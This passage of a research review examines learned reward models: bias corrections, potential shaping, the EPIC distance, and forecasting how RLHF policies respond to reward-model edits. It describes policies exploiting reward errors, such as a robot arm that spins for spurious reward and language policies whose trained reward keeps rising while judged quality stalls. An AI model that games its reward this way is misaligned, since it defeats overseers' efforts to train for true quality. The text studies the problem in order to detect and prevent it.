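Lamparth and colleagues also prove that one can distinguish the outcomes by measuring true quality and every spurious feature in the outputs of policies trained with and without the correction. This is less surprising because they define the outcomes by these measurements. The practical difficulty is knowing which features to measure.

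They then re-tested two published corrections by using the corrected reward models to pick the best of several answers. One correction fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length and subtracts it from the reward. Across five reward models, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now tended to score shorter answers higher. For three of them, this tendency was stronger than their length bias had been before the correction, in either direction. On school maths problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher. Picking the best answer means comparing answers to the same prompt, so the near-zero correlation across all prompts was misleading.

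The other correction came from the earlier study by Fein and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this one. It still improved results for four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections, and none had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another problem. Twelve studies reported better outputs from the policy but did not measure enough other features. Five corrections reduced true quality in at least one setting, and the remaining 13 studies did not measure the effect on the policy's true quality.

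They recommend testing every correction with two or more starting policies and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs. These features can be connected in unexpected ways. For example, in 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the prompt and the model. A search like the one by Wang and colleagues could suggest more features to track, but each would have to be measured again in the trained policy's outputs.

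## From a changed reward to a changed policy

People probe a learned reward mainly to find out what a policy trained on it will do. A reward difference alone isn't enough to predict this, because the best policy depends on how the rewards for many outcomes compare. An edit can therefore change the reward a lot without revealing anything that matters much for training, and a small reward error elsewhere can ruin a policy.

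### Changes that leave the best policy the same

Michaud and colleagues give two examples. Multiplying every reward by a large positive constant changes all the numbers but not the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change two numbers only slightly, but the resulting policy leads to the wrong state.

Potential shaping is a less obvious harmless change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same if the reward becomes

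R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained by entering it. Over a long run, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which no policy can influence. Any other added term can change the best policy in some environment.

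This is awkward for anyone who edits states. If an edit changes only s′, shaping turns its reward difference Δ into

Δ′ = Δ + γ(Φ(edited s′) − Φ(s′)).

Since the potential Φ can be anything, two rewards with the same best policy can give completely different reward differences for the same edit. Comparing two routes of equal length with the same start and end avoids this problem, because the potential adds the same amount to both.

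Reward models for text leave less room for this. They score a whole answer once, so shaping can only add a constant to every answer to a prompt, and the constant cancels when an editor changes the answer. Scale matters more, because developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point π₀. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

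Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves further from where it started.

Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that shaping can also make the best policy easier or harder for training to find. To make rewards readable, their program searches for the shaping potential that makes a reward as sparse or as smooth as possible, and a person then inspects the result. In a 10×10 gridworld, it recovered a simple goal reward that a random potential had obscured. Rewards learned from preference comparisons still looked noisy afterwards, which suggests that much of the noise was real error. An editor could simplify a reward this way and then test the simplified version.

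### EPIC and its need for a reference

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It measures the distance between two rewards while ignoring scale and potential shaping. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

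where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. Any potential in R cancels out here. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

EPIC can distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour in a trained policy. On a 3×3 grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards with an EPIC distance of 0.27. Both lead to the same best route if every move succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour around a heavily penalised square worthwhile.

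A small distance also limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other, provided the sample covers the transitions that both best policies make. A large distance does not guarantee a loss. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same return under any reward. The limit can also be too loose to help, because it grows with the size of the reward and not with the gap in return between the best and worst policies. *STARC* (2023) calls a distance "sound" if it limits the loss relative to that gap, and proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound.

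EPIC can show that a learned reward is wrong only by comparing it with a correct one, which is rarely available outside games and simulators. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards and placing more trust in a large cluster of similar ones. This could easily fail when the networks share training data, since they might all have learned to reward the brake light.

The measured distance between two rewards also depends on which transitions are used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and close to 0 on an expert's. But a policy trained on Mirage earned a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. A sample that mixed random and expert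 moves reached the remote spot more often and gave a distance of 0.397.

Wider samples can include transitions outside a learned reward's training data, where its outputs may be inaccurate. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out this problem in EPIC's standard form.

### Policies trained on the distorted rewards

Michaud and colleagues trained policies on the rewards they had edited. In TwoGoals, the gridworld with goals in two corners, these policies earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, although the learned reward was only about 0 on a goal and slightly lower elsewhere.

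The outputs suggest why. If "slightly less" means −0.1, the learned reward is 0.1 times the true reward, minus 0.1. The scaling doesn't change the optimal policy, and subtracting a constant is potential shaping with the same Φ everywhere. If the episode ends at the goal, the constant affects the total reward, but it only gives the agent another reason to finish quickly. An edit that adds a second goal therefore lowers the output by about 1 when the agent succeeds, without changing what the agent should do.

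For the Atari games, they trained each policy for 10 million time steps. The learned rewards came from screens that showed the score, and the table gives the true return of each policy:

| Game | Score display | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
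| Seaquest | removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

With the score removed, the policy trained on the learned reward earned 58% of the return of the policy trained on the true reward in Seaquest, up from 41%. In Breakout the ratio fell slightly. An auditor would have expected a larger drop in Seaquest, because removing the score had disturbed only that game's learned reward. The Seaquest ratio rose partly because the policy trained on the true reward lost almost half its return without the score.

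The table gives no spread, so some of these differences could be chance. Repeated runs can vary widely. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) found this in six gridworld tasks with planted spurious features, reported in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In one task, the agent had to cross a row of lava while carrying a glass of water, which became calm whenever the agent stopped moving, as it did at the goal. With standard preference learning, the average return over five runs was 8.70, with a standard deviation of 12.83. The main difference between good and bad runs was whether the learned reward had picked up the spurious goal.

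The Breakout results are another reason to doubt edits. The learned reward gave 0 or 1 at the right moments with or without the score, yet policies trained on it earned less than 40% of the return of policies trained on the true reward. This may be because the network had learned only from an expert's play, while a new policy starts by playing badly and reaches screens that the expert's play didn't include. Removing the score would not reveal errors on those screens.

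Michaud and colleagues also imagined an object that deletes every goal block when the agent reaches it. The hand-made edit had shown that the learned reward outputs about 1 for a grid with no goals, so it would encourage the agent to seek out this object even though the true return would be 0. The error was harmless in CoinFlipGoal and TwoGoals because no action could create such a grid. The learned reward would make the same error in a game with the goal-deleting object, but the policy could exploit it there.

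### Accurate rewards and failing policies

In the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues, the learned rewards looked accurate and the policies failed:

| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance between the arm's tip and the target and on the force at the joints. To find out why the failing policy spun the arm, Tien and colleagues made a saliency map of the learned reward's gradient for each input feature over one run of that policy. They placed a map of how widely each feature had varied beside it. The learned reward had several wrong slopes; for example, it increased with the vertical difference between tip and target, and it rewarded force at one joint instead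 of penalising it.

The most important error looked minor on the gradient map, where the reward rose only slightly with the angular velocity of each part of the arm. It rose because high speed and high reward were slightly correlated in the training data. But the range map showed that the spinning policy had pushed these velocities very high.

An invented example shows how a small slope can take over. Suppose the learned reward is

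R = −10 × distance + 0.1 × speed,

and the training data contain distances from 0 to 0.4 and speeds from 0 to 5. Distance can change the reward by 4 and speed by only 0.5, so the reward ranks most training pairs correctly. An arm resting on the target gets 0. If the arm can spin at a speed of 100, it gets at least 6 even at the greatest distance, so training favours spinning.

An edit could have exposed this before training, but only if it was large enough. In this example, raising the speed from 0 to 5 changes the reward by 0.5, which an auditor might dismiss. Raising it to 100 changes the reward by 10. The auditor therefore needs to know how far a policy could change the feature, and the recordings may not show this. Tien and colleagues got their range map from a policy they had already trained.

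In the feeding task, the learned reward's slope for the spoon's position stayed almost constant as the spoon passed the mouth, but a correct reward's slope would change sign there. In Itch Scratching, the learned reward gave too much weight to the movement of two joints, and the robot turned the end of its arm in a circle near the itch. Removing the irrelevant features, including the velocities, greatly improved the Reacher policy but did not help with feeding, where the main error involved a feature that the true reward also uses.

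EPIC would not have reliably predicted these failures, even with the true reward available. For the feeding task, Tien and colleagues compared a reward learned from noisy preferences with one learned from clean preferences. The noisy one was closer to the true reward on the training data (an EPIC distance of 0.136 versus 0.165), but farther from it on the states that policies visited during training (0.164 versus 0.130).

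A policy can fail even when the learned reward is good. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal has to run, a good policy scored 816 under the reward learned from the largest dataset, while the poor policy trained on that reward scored 191. The learned reward ranked the two policies correctly, but policy training had failed to optimise it.

### Errors that a text policy may never meet

A policy that writes text starts training by giving the answers it already tends to give. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved for a simplified policy with a single prompt that wrong rewards hardly affect training if they apply only to sufficiently unlikely answers. The longer the training, the rarer those answers must be. This may apply to triple spacing, which appeared in none of the sampled answers in the search that found it. A policy that never writes triple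 spaces gets no reward for them. The Reacher arm, by contrast, could speed up gradually and gain a little reward each time.

An error in the reward can even help a policy learn. In one simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. A policy that started out much more likely to give the mediocre answer got stuck on it for a long time. Wrongly lowering the mediocre answer's reward to −1 moved the policy directly towards the best answer. An auditor who compared the two rewards would have found an error of 1.8 and probably tried to correct it.

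These results help explain why a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs is a poor predictor of how well training with it works. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and judged quality with another reward model. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in quality was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. Ignoring errors on answers that scored below the policy's average usually raised the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4.

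### Forecasting training from edits

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether edits predict training. The researchers retrained a reward model to value four features more or less than before: headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. To measure the change, they deleted each feature from answers and recorded how much the score fell. They then trained policies from six starting points with each new reward model and with an unchanged control, for 54 runs in all.

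Before the runs, they made two forecasts of how often each feature would appear. One used the reward differences from the deletions, together with how the features varied with one another in the policy's answers. The other used no edited answers:

change in feature f ≈ κ × Cov(f, r_new − r_old).

The covariance is taken over answers to the same prompt. It is positive if answers with more of the feature gained more reward from the change of reward model. The constant κ describes how far training moves the policy, and the researchers fitted it to the results.

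After about 200 steps, both forecasts had the right direction for all 20 changes whose predicted sign was the same at every starting point. They differed on size. For headers, list markers and length together, the covariance accounted for 82% of the change and the deletions for 50%. (Both figures leave out two of the eight altered reward models, because they made answers run to the length limit.)

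Most of the gap came from length, where the shares were 84% and 7%. This comparison slightly understates how well edits predict, since the researchers could not delete length and so did not measure its effect. When they added the effect of deleting a random sentence, the deletion forecast's share rose from 50% to 73%. Interactions may explain some of the remaining gap. Deleting headers and bold type lowered the original reward model's score by 0.174 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.485.

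The covariance also did better than deletions when the reward model was replaced with one trained on more data or built on another language model. With κ fitted to those runs, it accounted for 77% of the change, compared with 30% for deletions. All the experiments used one policy with 1.7 billion parameters, so the percentages could be quite different for larger models.

Covariance predicts training better because a policy learns from whole answers. If good answers tend to contain a certain phrase, training can make the phrase more common even though adding it to an answer does not raise the reward. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that reward models that did not favour a keyword in paired edits still favoured answers containing it when used to choose among sampled answers.

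An edit measures how much a feature by itself changes the reward model's score, so it can show whether a rise in that feature would be due to an error in the reward or a side effect of something else. To predict the rise, an auditor also needs samples from the policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend about 16 answers per prompt, which takes far less computation than a training run.

It is harder to forecast whether the answers will get better. In the same test setup, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports a run in which quality, as judged by stronger reward models, stopped improving after 370 steps while the trained reward kept rising. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the covariance to forecast how each altered reward model would change the gap between the trained reward and the judged quality. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking correlated at 0.94 with the observed one. By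 steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the reward models that had looked best early on tended to be the worst. The ranking did not reverse for the three real replacements.

The reversal seemed to track how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the policy moved furthest when the new reward model valued headers less. As the policy changes, the answers it can be rewarded for also change. When the researchers computed the covariance again later in training, the incentive created by lowering the value of headers had more than doubled in one setting and changed sign in another. They could measure this shift at a checkpoint but could not predict it before training began.
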